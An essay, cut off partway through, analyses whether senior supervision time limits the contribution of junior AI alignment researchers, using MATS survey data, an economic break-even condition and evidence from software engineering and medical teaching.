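# Senior supervision time as a limit on what junior researchers add to AI alignment

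## How juniors enter alignment research and why senior time is said to be scarce

AI alignment researchers try to make AI systems do what their developers and users intend, and to detect when they don't. Much of this work involves experiments on language models. Some researchers study how scheming arises by building models that scheme against their overseers. Others look inside a model to learn why it took an action that seemed alarming. Still others work on more mathematical or philosophical questions, such as when people could justifiably trust an AI system.

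Newcomers mostly learn alignment research by doing a project under an experienced researcher. A junior is a researcher who cannot yet choose, run and check a project without regular help. A senior can set a direction and judge results independently, and has other valuable uses for the time spent supervising. On a typical project, the junior writes the code, runs the experiments and drafts the paper. The senior proposes the question or approves the junior's own, reviews results with the junior about once a week, answers messages between meetings and comments on drafts.

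MATS, a research fellowship based in Berkeley and London, publishes descriptions of what each of its supervisors offers, and these vary a good deal. One biosecurity supervisor promises strategic advice twice a week but won't debug code. A pair of supervisors who work on cybersecurity tests set the project's direction and leave the tactics to the junior researcher.

Much of what a senior researcher contributes is research taste, the judgement of which questions and experiments are worth pursuing and when to stop, which is hard to learn from reading. Ryan Kidd, who co-directs MATS, argues that training a researcher often takes an apprenticeship, partly because some of the knowledge is hard to put into words, and that mentors who can provide one are scarce.

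### The MATS programme

MATS (originally the ML Alignment & Theory Scholars programme) started in late 2021. By January 2026 it had supported more than 500 researchers, according to MATS (2026), and a job advertisement from that September, MATS's *(Senior) Program Manager, Mentor Selection* (2026), puts the current intake at about 300 a year. Three kinds of people take part:

- A fellow is a junior on the programme. Older MATS documents say "scholar".
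- A mentor is a senior who supervises fellows, usually alongside research of their own. Many mentors work at AI companies such as Anthropic and Google DeepMind, or at nonprofits such as Redwood Research.
- A research manager is a MATS employee who meets most fellows and mentors weekly, tracks progress and helps when a project stalls. Technical judgement stays mainly with the mentor. The advertisement for the post, MATS's *Research Manager* (2026), asks for two to five years' experience in some mix of managing projects or people, research, policy work and mentoring, so a research manager need not be an experienced alignment researcher.

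The autumn 2026 cohort ran for ten weeks, from 28 September to 4 December. Fellows normally work full time. They settle on a project with their mentor in the early weeks, submit a written plan around the middle and present their results at the end. They can then apply for a funded extension of six to twelve months, and about three quarters continue into it. MATS estimates that the extension makes up about 60% of all the time fellows spend on the programme. A mentor who takes on a fellow will therefore quite likely supervise them for most of a year, though with less frequent contact after the first phase.

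MATS requires no previous experience in AI safety, but the people it admits are rarely beginners in a general sense. In the winter 2023-24 cohort, Rocket, Vaughan and colleagues, in *MATS Winter 2023-24 Retrospective*, found that 48% were studying for a degree and another 10% already held a PhD. That cohort had 63 fellows. The retrospective gives the number of mentors as 20 in its introduction and 23 in its section on mentors. MATS has grown since, with MATS reporting 98 fellows for summer 2025 and MATS announcing 120 for summer 2026:

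| Cohort | Fellows | Mentors | Fellows per mentor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Winter 2023-24 | 63 | 20 or 23 | 3.2 or 2.7 |
| Summer 2025 | 98 | 57 | 1.7 |
| Summer 2026 | 120 | 100 | 1.2 |

The table shows that MATS has added mentors faster than it has added fellows. The last column is a poor measure of any one mentor's workload, because several mentors often share a project and some take far more fellows than others. Neel Nanda, who works on interpreting the internals of models, has worked with about 60 fellows over the years.

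### One claim about a junior, another about the field

The argument that senior time is scarce combines two claims.

The claim about a single junior is that their usable output must be worth at least the senior hours and money spent on it, which is the break-even condition. A result that the senior has to redo does not count as usable. The senior hours are valued at their opportunity cost, meaning the value of what the senior would otherwise have produced. Senior alignment researchers usually do have other research to give up. When Rocket and colleagues asked mentors what they would give up to take on one more fellow, 95% said the time would come out of their own projects.

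While raising funds for the 2026 cohorts, Kidd put the cost of each additional fellow at $40,800. The cost may be higher now. For the winter 2027 cohort, MATS offers a stipend of $19,200 and $24,000 of computing, which alone exceed Kidd's figure if a fellow uses the whole computing allowance.

Senior time is said to be the binding constraint on alignment research, meaning that more of it would raise total output now, while more of the other inputs alone would not. If so, recruiting another hundred juniors, or finding the money to pay them, achieves little until somebody is free to supervise them.

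Either claim can hold without the other. Suppose every fellow adds much more to research than their supervision takes away, but the programme has stipends for only half the fellows its mentors would like. Money is then the limit. Something like this happened in winter 2023-24, when MATS was short of funds and could not give most mentors as many fellows as they had asked for. In a field with few juniors and plenty of seniors willing to help, senior time is not the limit, but supervising a junior whose experiments nobody can use still takes more from research than it adds.

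When senior time is the limiting factor, an hour spent supervising one junior is an hour that another, perhaps better, junior does not get. Some juniors who would have been worth supervising in a less crowded field no longer are, even though they are just as capable. A shortage of seniors can therefore make a programme reject people it would have accepted a few years earlier, so a large number of rejected applicants is weak evidence that the applicants were poor.

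### Where the claim about the field comes from

The claim that senior time is scarce is almost as old as MATS. In April 2022 the Stanford Existential Risks Initiative (SERI), which then ran the programme, advertised its second cohort and wrote that "our limiting constraint is mentor time" (SERI, 2022). For that reason, it would rather reject a strong applicant than admit a weak one. SERI also hoped that fellows would be directly useful to their mentors as research assistants, so that mentoring would help the mentor fairly soon as well as producing a trained researcher later.

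Two years later, Rocket and colleagues repeated the sentence about mentor time word for word, but they also said that MATS was bottlenecked on funding for fellows as well as mentor time. More recent MATS documents make it less clear that mentor time is a constraint on the programme. In summer 2025, 115 people applied to mentor and MATS took on 57. The September 2026 job advertisement lists the programme's resource constraints as funding, office space, housing and research managers, but not mentor time. Whatever limits MATS itself, the claim about the wider field needs evidence from outside the programme.

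The main attempt to gather evidence is a report that John Teichman wrote for MATS. In the last quarter of 2025 he interviewed 23 people, typically team leads, programme leads, founders and hiring managers, from AI companies, nonprofit and for-profit safety organisations, think tanks, funders and government bodies. His central finding is that organisations cannot absorb the talented juniors now arriving because they have too few senior people able to supervise them. According to Teichman, this holds even where money is available, because each senior can guide only a limited number of juniors before quality suffers, and an organisation that grows too fast overwhelms the seniors it has. Employers respond by hiring mainly people who need little supervision. Some larger organisations did have the capacity to take more people, but internal rules on headcount stopped them.

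Teichman's interviewees also thought that AI tools were making the shortage worse. Experienced engineers notice when AI-written code is badly designed and correct it, while junior engineers often accept it and build something that somebody must later rewrite. Organisations expected to want fewer juniors for purely technical execution within two to five years. If they are right, senior time is becoming more valuable, because a senior directing AI systems can do much of the work that used to require juniors. The interviewees run teams, so they are well placed to see what juniors get wrong, but they may also be inclined to rate experience highly. Teichman did not compare the output of juniors and seniors using the same tools.

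The report acknowledges that it is a synthesis of impressions from interviews and did not attempt to measure anything, that MATS chose the organisations according to its own understanding of the field, and that the findings on governance and policy are weaker because fewer interviews covered them. MATS also has a stake in the subject, since its business is pairing juniors with seniors. The finding still deserves attention, because the 23 interviewees have direct experience of hiring and supervision and the complaint is specific. But while the interviews show that many organisations feel short of supervisors, they don't show that another supervisor would add more than the same money spent on something else.

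Teichman's report updates an earlier one, *Talent Needs of Technical AI Safety Teams*, for which yams, Jones and colleagues held 31 interviews in the winter and spring of 2024. In the comments on the earlier report, one participant recalled that many interviewees wanted about 50 more people to run experiments, 10 to manage them and one or two to set new directions. The commenter thought each research agenda could probably absorb more than a hundred additional experimenters if not for "managerial bottlenecks and, to a lesser extent, funding constraints". On this account the shortage is of managers, who don't necessarily need the judgement to choose a research direction. This makes a large practical difference, because managers are probably easier to recruit from other fields than senior researchers are. When a reader of the newer report asked how well the 2024 predictions had held up, someone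 replied on behalf of MATS that nobody had explicitly assessed them, though they seemed right in direction.

*Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (2026), a review of posts and documents about hiring and training collected in late April 2026, has the best available figure for the number of juniors. It estimates the number of fellows finishing technical research fellowships in 2026 at 2,000 to 2,500. MATS, with about 300 fellows a year, would account for roughly one in seven. The review does not show how it reached the total, and the programmes included probably differ a lot in how much senior time they use, since some are short or remote.

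Judging whether senior time is scarce also requires a count of seniors. Rocket and colleagues put the field at about 500 technical researchers in early 2024, and the 2026 review found no high-quality estimate of the whole field more recent than 2023. Nobody seems to know how many seniors were available to supervise this year's fellows. The review concludes that juniors are plentiful and senior mentors scarce. It relies mostly on Teichman for this, though it also mentions research by BlueDot, a training organisation, that points the same way. The reviewer, who had been in the field for four months, warns that nearly every section leans on material from MATS and Kidd, so agreement between these sources is weaker evidence than their number suggests.

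### The winter 2023-24 surveys

The surveys that Rocket and colleagues ran during the winter 2023-24 cohort are still the most detailed source on how mentors and fellows interact. Fellows rated their own skills at the start and at the end, and 56 of the 63 completed the final survey. Mentors rated their fellows halfway through. MATS also asked both groups to estimate things that are hard to observe, such as how many productive hours they had gained from having a research manager, or what they would have done that winter without the programme. MATS's pages on its 2025 and 2026 cohorts give newer headcounts but no comparable survey of mentors.

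These surveys have several limitations. They are nearly three years old, and in late 2025 some teams at AI companies told Teichman that AI had "completely changed" their way of working within three years. Respondents estimated their hours from memory rather than logging them. Fellows also had reason to be polite, since a mentor's endorsement affected their chances of an extension, and MATS notes that fellows sometimes hide problems from mentors for this reason. Dividing the totals by the averages for the questions about research managers suggests that only about 15 mentors answered them. Of the 23 mentors in the retrospective's fuller list, 16 were new to MATS, so their answers may reflect a first attempt at mentoring there more than settled practice. The fellows were also a select group, since MATS accepted only 15% of 429 applicants.

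The shortage of funds that winter left most mentors with fewer fellows than they had asked for, so the surveys mainly cover seniors who still had room for another junior. Only 20% of mentors said that an additional fellow would have taken time away from the fellows they already had. The surveys are informative about how much of their own research seniors give up to supervise one more junior. They are much less informative about seniors who already have as many juniors as they can handle, which is the situation that the claim about the field describes.

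## When supervising one more junior is worth it

Suppose a senior could spend *s* hours supervising one more junior. If the senior declines, those hours go into other work worth *w* dollars an hour, and the funder keeps the *c* dollars the junior would have cost. If the senior accepts, the field gives up both, and gains the junior's usable output, worth *v*, plus a later benefit *b* from having trained someone. Supervision therefore pays when

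*v* + *b* > *w* × *s* + *c*

The terms need to be fairly exact for the condition to be any use:

- *v* is the value of the junior's usable output during the project, counting only work that nobody would otherwise have done.
- *b* is the present value of what comes later, mainly the better research the junior can do because of the training.
- *s* is all the senior time the junior uses. It includes selection, reading drafts and correcting mistakes as well as meetings.
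- *w* is the opportunity cost of a senior hour.
- *c* is money: the stipend, computing, housing and office space.

Only *c* and *s* are at all easy to measure. A programme can get *c* from its accounts, and a mentor could log *s*. The other three terms require judgement. A year or two later, people can usually tell whether a result held up, but they still have to decide what it was worth.

The condition closely resembles one in economics for firms that train their workers. Becker's *Investment in Human Capital* (1962) showed that, in equilibrium, a profit-maximising firm in a competitive market has MP′ + G = W + C. MP′ is what the trainee could have produced by working instead of learning, G is the present value of the firm's later receipts from the trainee minus its later outlays, W is the wage, and C is the cost of training. Becker included other people's teaching time in C because they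 could have spent it producing something. For the same reason, *w* × *s* is a cost in the condition above, and G corresponds to *b*.

This accounting is close to a truism. Hardly anyone thinks a field should put more into juniors than it gets back, and someone who sets *b* high enough can justify supervising almost anybody. The strength of the argument therefore depends on the sizes of *w*, *s* and *b*.

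### Work that nobody would otherwise have done

A fellow's paper can be excellent and still add little if the same research would have appeared anyway. When Rocket and colleagues asked fellows what they would most likely have done that winter without MATS, 24% said independent alignment research without a mentor and 13% said alignment research with one. For these fellows, *v* is the difference between what they produced at MATS and what they would have produced without it. Another 21% said they would have been working at a technology company outside alignment, so nearly everything they produced at MATS counts toward *v*.

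Mentors' answers are also mixed. One said that a project on benchmarking interpretability methods was getting done and "otherwise wouldn't have". Another guessed that two fewer people would have done a fellowship of this kind if they hadn't mentored. Those people would quite possibly not have been the mentor's own two fellows, since at least one of the fellows seemed to have an offer from another mentor. In that case, the mentor's contribution is the output of whoever would have missed out, who may be weaker than the fellow the mentor supervised.

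Sometimes the junior does work that the senior would otherwise have done, so the gain is the senior's time. If a senior spends 20 hours supervising an experiment that would have taken them 100 hours alone, the junior has saved 80 senior hours, and *s* is effectively minus 80. Counting the experiment in *v* as well would count the same gain twice.

### A ten-week example

Fellows in winter 2023-24 reported that their mentors spent a median of 2 hours a week communicating with them, and a mean of 3. Judging by what mentors said research managers' help was worth, they valued an hour of their own time at roughly $690. At that rate, 2 hours a week over ten weeks costs $13,800 of senior time, and 3 hours a week costs $20,700.

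These figures leave out selection, and probably much of the time mentors spend alone reading drafts and checking results. Selection time per fellow depends heavily on how choosy the mentor is, and acceptance rates that winter ranged from 2.6% to 33% between mentors. If each application takes ten minutes (an invented figure), the choosiest mentor spends almost six and a half hours per fellow admitted, and the least choosy spends half an hour. Some mentors do far more than read applications. Neel Nanda put 30 people through a month of remote training, including live sessions, and took on 10 of them.

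The table adds 5 hours for selection and an hour a week for review, both of which are assumptions. It also adds $40,800, Kidd's estimate of the cost of an additional fellow in the 2026 cohorts.

| Costs included | 2 hours a week | 3 hours a week |
|---|---|---|
| Communication only | 20 hours, $13,800 | 30 hours, $20,700 |
| Plus selection and review | 35 hours, $24,150 | 45 hours, $31,050 |
| Plus money | $64,950 | $71,850 |

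Selection and review raise the cost of senior time by 75% in one column and 50% in the other, so an estimate of supervision time depends a good deal on whether it includes them. They raise the total by less than a fifth, because money is the larger part of it. This counts slightly against the view that senior time is what makes juniors expensive. At 35 hours, senior time costs more than the money only if an hour is worth more than about $1,170, and at 45 hours only if it is worth more than about $910. Even $690 an hour comes to about $1.4 million over a 2,000-hour working year. The total also combines an hourly value from early 2024 with a money cost for 2026, so it gives only a rough sense of scale.

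The result may be easier to judge in hours. Dividing the totals by $690 gives 94 and 104 hours. A fellow is worth supervising if their ten weeks of full-time work, plus whatever the training leads to, is worth about as much as two and a half weeks of the senior's work. A productive fellow could plausibly manage that, but one whose project fails in week eight probably couldn't unless the training counts for a lot.

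Dividing both sides of the condition by *w* gives

(*v* + *b*) / *w* > *s* + *c* / *w*

An hour of a senior's research may be worth far more than $690, perhaps $2,000. Juniors' research is then probably worth more too, while the stipend stays the same. At $2,000 an hour, $40,800 equals about 20 senior hours instead of 59, so a fellow who uses 35 senior hours needs to produce research worth 55 senior hours instead of 94. A high value of senior time therefore isn't in itself a reason to take fewer juniors, provided they produce the same kind of research as the senior. A junior fails the test by using many senior hours for each senior hour's worth of research they produce.

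### Ranking juniors when senior hours are fixed

The example assumes the senior can buy more supervision time at $690 an hour. Often a senior has a fixed number of hours for supervision and more candidates than they can supervise in that time. The senior should then subtract each junior's monetary cost from the value of their output, and rank juniors by the result per senior hour.

Suppose two invented juniors, Asha and Ben, are available. Asha would produce work worth $60,000 after money costs and need 60 hours of supervision, while Ben would produce $40,000 and need 20 hours. Ben is the better choice because he returns $2,000 for each senior hour and Asha returns $1,000. A senior with 60 hours could get $60,000 from Asha or $120,000 from three juniors like Ben. Even if there is only one Ben, the senior could supervise him and spend the other 40 hours on research worth $690 an hour, for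 a total of $67,600.

Management accountants teach the same rule for factories. In the example in Iowa State University's *Optimum Product Mix*, a single technician has to finish two products. One earns $700 a unit after materials and takes eight minutes to finish, which is $87.50 a minute. The other earns $550 and takes five minutes, which is $110 a minute. The factory does best by making only the second product, even though it earns less per unit.

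Fixed hours also change *w*, because it then depends on who else is applying. If the senior would otherwise do research worth $690 an hour, Asha passes the test, because her 60 hours cost $41,400 and she returns $60,000. If more juniors like Ben are waiting, the best alternative use of an hour is worth $2,000, so Asha's 60 hours cost $120,000 and she fails. When senior time is scarce, a survey or a salary therefore isn't enough to determine *w*.

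The rule also applies to tasks. Persuading a junior to drop a hopeless question in week one might take an hour and save a month, while an hour spent tidying the junior's figures saves about an hour. A senior who is short of time should start with the most valuable task and work down until the hours run out, even if this leaves some useful things undone.

Ranking by a single ratio works only when a single resource is scarce. When Iowa State University's factory moves a technician, leaving both inspection and finishing time short, its best plan becomes making 400 units of one product and 200 of the other. This earns $360,000, compared with at most $330,000 from making only one product. MATS was short of both mentor time and money for fellows in winter 2023-24, so neither output per senior hour nor output per dollar alone would have ranked fellows correctly. The best cohort might have included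 both a fellow who needed a lot of supervision but brought their own funding and an expensive fellow who needed very little supervision.

### The average junior and the last one

A programme can be worth running even if its last junior isn't worth supervising. For example, a mentor might have four fellows who each cost $60,000 in senior time and money. The benefits from them, *v* + *b*, are $150,000, $80,000, $70,000 and $30,000. The average benefit is $82,500, which is above the cost, and the group produces a surplus of $90,000. Without the fourth fellow, the surplus would be $120,000.

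Most evaluations of alignment programmes describe whole cohorts, so they don't show whether the last few fellows admitted were worth supervising. MATS believes that most of the expected value of its applicants comes from a small number of the most promising people. If so, the average fellow could contribute several times what their supervision takes, even if the last few lose the field time overall. MATS also describes the applicants it only just rejects as "generally quite talented", which suggests that the last few it admits may be worth supervising, but it has not published a comparison of how the people just above and just below its bar turned out.

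Rocket and colleagues explain that, when money was short, MATS gave places to mentors according to how valuable one more fellow would be to each. An experienced mentor might get four fellows before a less experienced one got any, but a new mentor's first fellow could be worth more than an experienced mentor's eighth. The same reasoning applies to the stipend. By cutting it from $40 to $30 an hour, MATS could accept about 18 more fellows, and the benefit of the cut depends on what those 18 added, not on what the other 45 achieved.

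Each additional junior can also take a senior's time from more valuable research than the last one did, because seniors presumably give up their least valuable work first. A fifth of mentors said that another fellow would take time from their existing fellows. In those cases, whatever the existing fellows lose also counts against taking on another.

### Why the mentor's calculation differs from the field's

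The condition adds costs and benefits across the whole field, but the mentor decides whether to supervise, and much of *b* goes to other people. Becker distinguished specific training, which is mainly useful to the firm that provides it, from general training, which is useful to many firms. A firm can't recover the cost of general training, because the trainee can leave for an employer who will pay for the skills. Becker concluded that trainees must pay for general training themselves, by accepting lower wages while they learn.

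Research skill in alignment is mostly general in this sense. Some evidence suggests that fellows would pay for it by accepting lower stipends, as Becker predicted. MATS alumni said they would have taken part for an average of $2,160 a month, less than half the $4,800 on offer that winter, and 35% would have taken part for nothing. They already knew how the programme had gone, so they may have understated the stipend they would have needed beforehand. A lower stipend also saves the funder money but doesn't compensate the mentor for their time.

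Fellows can work for their mentors in return for supervision. *Relational Knowledge Transfers* (Garicano and Rayo, 2013) models a novice with no money who produces things for an expert in return for training, and who can leave at any time with whatever they have learned. The expert therefore teaches slowly, so that the novice always has a reason to stay. In the published version of the model (Garicano and Rayo, 2017), the expert first teaches the novice enough, for free, to produce 1/e of full output, or about 37%. The novice then works for the expert to get the rest of the knowledge, and the arrangement lasts longer than is efficient.

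The basic model assumes that teaching takes none of the expert's time, whereas the complaint in alignment is about how many hours it takes. Nothing in MATS's surveys suggests that mentors hold back what they know to keep their fellows. In an extension of the model that seems more relevant, novices ask fewer questions as they learn, which frees the expert to help other novices. A fellow who stays for a six-month extension may therefore need much less supervision per week than in the first phase, and estimates based only on the first ten weeks would miss this.

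Kuang, Liu and Wei (2025), in *Incentivizing Knowledge Transfers*, study a case closer to a funded fellowship, in which a third party pays the expert to train the novice. The expert worries that the novice will become a competitor, so the payment has to cover the expert's future losses. If teaching also takes effort, the payment has to cover that too, and reducing the effort speeds up the training. They also consider experts who retire, in which case the organisation has to pay a "catch-up cost" to bring an undertrained successor up to standard. We can think of *b* partly as the catch-up cost the field would later pay to fill senior posts with people whom nobody had trained.

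AI changes both *v* and *b*. Juniors have traditionally done routine work in exchange for training, but Garicano and Rayo, in *Training in the Age of AI*, point out that AI now does more and more of that work. A senior who can give the same experiments to an AI agent should count in *v* only what the junior adds beyond the agent's work. AI may also make fully trained people more productive, which raises *b*. Garicano and Rayo compare the output of a fully trained person with that of a novice who knows just enough to outperform AI. Kellogg Insight's *Are Apprentices an Endangered Species?* (2026) reports their result that an apprenticeship is guaranteed to be worthwhile if this ratio is above e, about 2.72. Below that, it may or may not be. The threshold comes from a model in which the expert profits from the apprentice's labour, so the exact number probably doesn't apply to fellowships, but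 comparing the two outputs is still relevant to them.

### The value of training

One objection to this argument is that it treats juniors only as assistants. Today's seniors were once juniors who took up somebody's time, and a field that supervises only people whose work makes up for that time within ten weeks will eventually run out of supervisors. The condition includes this training value as *b*, but the size of *b* still has to be estimated.

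Suppose that supervising a fellow raises the chance of the field gaining an extra year of a senior's work, about 2,000 hours. If the chance rises by one percentage point, the expected gain is 20 hours, which covers only the meetings in the lower-cost version of the ten-week example. If it rises by five points, the expected gain is 100 hours, which covers roughly the full cost, including money, even if the fellow produces nothing usable during the programme. The case for supervising a fellow therefore depends heavily on the size of this increase, which nobody has measured well enough to tell one point from five.

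The calculation also leaves out reasons the benefit may be smaller. Some fellows would have become seniors anyway, and any fellow who becomes one will need more supervision first. An hour of senior time several years from now may be worth much less than an hour today if the important alignment problems have to be solved soon. The benefit could even be negative. One commenter on *What is the expected value of working on AI safety?*, a cost-effectiveness model, argued that nobody should start a career in the field without a theory of why safety work has been harmful in the past.

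The surveys contain some evidence that fellows learn, but the units aren't much help. Over the winter 2023-24 programme, fellows' ratings of their own research taste rose by an average of 1.35 points out of 10. On the scale MATS gave them, 5 meant being able to notice when one is stuck and 8 meant typically finding and pursuing good directions independently, so the average rise was a little under half the distance between those two levels. There was no comparison group, and some fellows' self-ratings fell, perhaps because they had learned how much they didn't know.

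Mentors learn too, which is an easily forgotten part of *b*. MATS mentors estimated that the programme had made them 18% better at mentoring on average. One said they would now take two or three interns the following summer, whereas without MATS they might have felt confident enough to take only one or two. Some of the hours that mentor spent on fellows that winter would therefore lead to more supervision for someone else within a few months.

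## What supervision takes from a senior researcher

In the ten-week example, supervision came to 35 to 45 senior hours per fellow, but the hours for selection and review were guesses. A better estimate would have to cover everything a senior researcher does for one project, from reading the application to editing the finished paper.

### From application to paper

A supervisor's work starts months before the project does. For the cohort that began in January 2026, Neel Nanda asked applicants to spend about 12 hours on a research problem and send him what they had learned. According to his call for applicants, *I am looking for people who want to be supervised by me* (2025), the best 32 or so would do five weeks online, ending in a two-week research sprint in pairs, and about eight would go on to 12 weeks in Berkeley. Some of the effort Nanda puts into people he turns down still leads to research.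 In an earlier round, he helped eight to ten of them write papers based on their sprints, and five found other MATS mentors.

The time spent on ordinary interviews also adds up. *My experience applying to MATS 6.0* describes nine interviews in one week, more than most people have. Each took up an interviewer's time, and the applicant could accept only one place. A mentor may also go through selection and take nobody. Rocket, Gil and colleagues, reviewing the summer 2023 cohort, mention one who found no applicant good enough.

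The senior and junior researchers then have to agree on a question. In summer 2023, about a quarter of fellows had total control over their research direction, another quarter picked from a list or worked on an assigned project, and the rest were somewhere in between. The senior can assign a question quickly, but must have thought of it beforehand. If the junior brings an idea, the senior has to judge whether it can work, whether somebody has already done it and what result would count as an answer. Nanda argues that such judgement takes a long time to acquire but very little time to use. If so, an hour of the senior's time is probably more useful here than anywhere else in the project.

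A missed error also wastes the most time at this stage. Suppose the question can't be answered with the available models, and nobody notices until the end of week eight. The fellow has lost about 320 hours of work, and a mentor who spends 2 hours a week on the project has lost 16. Mistakes in experimental design can waste nearly as much time. If test questions have leaked into the training data, the fellow may have to rerun every experiment that used the data. A mislabelled graph in the final draft, by contrast, takes minutes to fix. This is a reason to concentrate supervision in the early weeks, although some questions look hopeless only after a month of work, and early supervision would not catch those.

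Once the project is under way, most contact happens in a weekly meeting. Nanda meets each pair of fellows for an hour and a half. He suggests other explanations for their results, helps them judge whether the evidence is strong enough, and points them to papers they have missed. A group of mentors at New York University, quoted by Rocket and colleagues, offered an hour a week for each project, group meetings, occasional individual meetings, and replies on Slack, usually within 48 hours. Contact between meetings varies widely. One fellow that winter had a mentor who read updates every day and sent new ideas several times a week. Another had a remote mentor who, by the end, met them for 20 to 30 minutes a week and gave almost no help on Slack.

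Mentors also differ in how closely they check the work. About half of the summer 2023 fellows said their mentor discussed only the high-level details of the project, and the rest said their mentor engaged more with the implementation. Mentors also fell into two groups by time spent, but Rocket and colleagues found no correlation between time and attention to detail. So even if we know that a mentor spends three hours a week with a fellow, we don't know whether anyone senior has read the code. A mentor who looks only at graphs will miss a bug that produces plausible graphs, and unless the junior finds it, the bug ends up in the paper.

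Much of the editing probably happens after the main programme ends. MATS expects fellows to turn their projects into publications during the extension, and Nanda's fellows often stay for another 3 to 12 months to finish their paper and sometimes publish a second. A survey at the end of ten weeks misses this editing time, as well as the references a mentor will likely write for the fellow later.

### Hours of contact

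The best figures on contact time with mentors are still the fellows' estimates from winter 2023-24, which have a median of 2 hours a week and a mean of 3. The mean is higher because some mentors spent far more than 2 hours.

More recent accounts give times only for the regular meeting, and the times differ. MATS's *Frequently asked questions* page gives a minimum of one hour a week with the mentor, plus more frequent contact on Slack. A newer account by a research manager in London gives a default of 30 minutes a week, which the mentor and fellow spend entirely on what the fellow has done and what to do next. Over ten weeks, the regular meeting would take at least 10 hours by MATS's figure and 5 by the London manager's, compared with 20 to 30 hours for all communication in the winter survey.

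These figures may be compatible, since a half-hour meeting plus messages and comments on drafts could easily come to 2 hours. Or mentors may now give each fellow less time, perhaps because more of them share projects. It's hard to say without a newer survey.

Short mentor meetings don't always save supervision time overall, because other people may end up doing the supervising. One winter fellow, who felt that mentorship had added little or nothing, said the mentor knew the project only at a high level. The fellow eventually got enough help from another fellow, a research manager and conversations with the rest of the cohort.

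Shared meetings make it hard to add these hours up. If a mentor meets two fellows together for an hour and a half, each fellow correctly reports an hour and a half, but the mentor hasn't spent three hours. If two mentors attend the same meeting, the error goes the other way. In each of the invented arrangements below, the fellows report three hours between them:

| Weekly arrangement | Hours reported by fellows, added together | Senior hours used |
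|---|---|---|
| One mentor meets two fellows together for 1.5 hours | 3 | 1.5 |
| One mentor meets two fellows separately for 1.5 hours each | 3 | 3 |
| Two mentors meet two fellows together for 1.5 hours | 3 | 3 |
| Two mentors meet one fellow for 3 hours | 3 | 6 |

In winter 2023-24, 63 fellows averaging 3 hours of meetings with mentors a week would have reported 189 hours in total. Across 20 mentors, that is about 9.5 hours each if every meeting was one-to-one, but only 4.7 if every mentor met fellows in pairs. Someone with a full-time research job could probably fit in 4.7 hours a week much more easily than 9.5.

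Group meetings save a mentor the most time when the fellows work on the same project. If they work on different projects, each fellow spends part of the meeting listening to the others' problems. One winter mentor switched from group to individual meetings after fellows asked for the change through their research manager.

### What mentors said they would give up

In the survey by Rocket and colleagues, 95% of mentors expected that taking on one more fellow would slow their own projects, and 20% expected that their other fellows would lose time. These percentages don't show how much time would be lost, because they count the loss of an afternoon the same as the loss of a month. The cohort had at most 23 mentors, so the 20% is four or five people.

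MATS also asked mentors how they would have spent the winter if they hadn't mentored. For 74%, mentoring took time from projects they were already pursuing outside MATS. The other 26% would have spent some of that time on projects they couldn't fit in during the programme. Some mentors would have mentored somewhere else, so MATS mostly took their supervision away from other juniors.

The surveys show that mentors expect to lose research time, but they don't measure how much less research mentors produce. Nobody seems to have compared alignment researchers' output with and without juniors, so evidence on the size of the loss has to come from other occupations.

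### Software engineers who sit near their teammates

Probably the most relevant measurement comes from software engineering. In *The Power of Proximity to Coworkers* (2023, results revised June 2026), Emanuel, Harrington and Pallais studied engineers at a large online retailer. Before the pandemic, some teams sat together in one building, while others were split between two buildings ten minutes' walk apart. Which kind of team an engineer ended up on often depended on whether there was a free desk near the team. When everyone went remote in 2020, the teams that had sat together lost more contact than the teams that were already split. Emanuel and colleagues compared how much each group changed. Lasting differences between the engineers can't explain a difference between those changes, and neither can pandemic effects that were equal for both groups.

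At this firm, two colleagues usually review a change to the main code before it goes live. In 70% of reviews, the reviewer has been at the firm longer than the author. While the offices were open, engineers on teams that sat together received 23.9% more comments on each change. Most of this gap disappeared when the offices closed. Emanuel and colleagues estimate that sitting together raises feedback by 18.3%, or about one and a half comments per change.

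The extra comments went mainly to people with a lot to learn. Engineers new to the firm lost about two comments per program when they stopped sitting with their teammates, and young engineers lost about two and a half. The study found no detectable change for engineers who were neither young nor new. Comments from people on other teams didn't change, which makes it unlikely that the projects had come to need less feedback.

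Senior engineers wrote less code when they sat with their teams. Before the offices closed, they wrote 0.76 fewer programs a month for the main codebase than senior engineers on split teams, at a firm where engineers typically wrote about two. The gap disappeared while everyone worked from home. After the firm told people to come back three days a week, engineers whose teammates were based in the same office wrote 0.91 fewer programs a month (11.7%) than those with distant teammates, and the more experienced engineers accounted for the difference.

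Younger engineers' code meanwhile got better. Those under 29 became 4.6 percentage points less likely to add files that were deleted within six months. Overall, 15% of programs added such files. When Emanuel and colleagues presented their findings at the firm, one senior engineer called the results "a punch in the gut". She had felt more productive at home and had worried that this was because she was mentoring less.

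The 11.7% figure is probably the better guide to the proportion lost, because the later data cover all the firm's code. The earlier loss, 0.76 programs out of roughly two, is proportionally much larger, but those data cover only the main codebase, and engineers may have been writing code elsewhere. The 11.7% may still understate the loss from working side by side all week, because engineers came in for an average of only 1.9 days. On a typical day, even an engineer whose whole team was based in the same office worked near only 27% of their teammates.

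Sitting near colleagues also brings distractions such as noise and small talk. If these were the main cause of the loss, juniors should have written less code too, but before the closure they wrote as much when sitting with their teams as when split from them. This favours the view that mentoring caused much of the loss, though it doesn't settle the matter, because the help juniors received may have made up for the distraction.

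There are several reasons to be careful about applying the 11.7% to alignment research:

- The firm's seniors weren't very senior. Before the closures, its engineers had an average age of 29 and had been there for 1.4 years. In the later data, anyone with more than 16 months at the firm counts as experienced. A mentor who sets the direction for a research team may have more to lose.
- Programs are easy to count, and research isn't. A senior who publishes three papers instead of four may have given up the weakest idea or the best one.
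- If a change to a website breaks something, the firm can often tell quickly and reverse it. A wrong research result can stand for years. A conscientious research supervisor therefore has to spend longer checking, while a less conscientious one might spend less time than the engineers did and let more errors through.

In the study, a ten-minute walk between buildings reduced feedback as much as being several states apart, and engineers who sat with their teams asked 48.4% more follow-up questions about comments on their code. A fellow whose mentor works in another city probably asks fewer questions too, which might be why remote mentors would report low hours. This saves the mentor time, but some of the unasked questions would have exposed a mistake.

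### Doctors who teach students in clinic

Doctors who take students are easier to observe than researchers, because their work comes in short visits that an observer can time. In *Impact of Medical Student Teaching on Family Physicians’ Use of Time* (Vinson, Paden and Devera-Sales, 1996), research assistants followed 22 family doctors in private practice for one day with a student and one day without. The assistants noted what the doctor was doing at random moments, about every four minutes on average.

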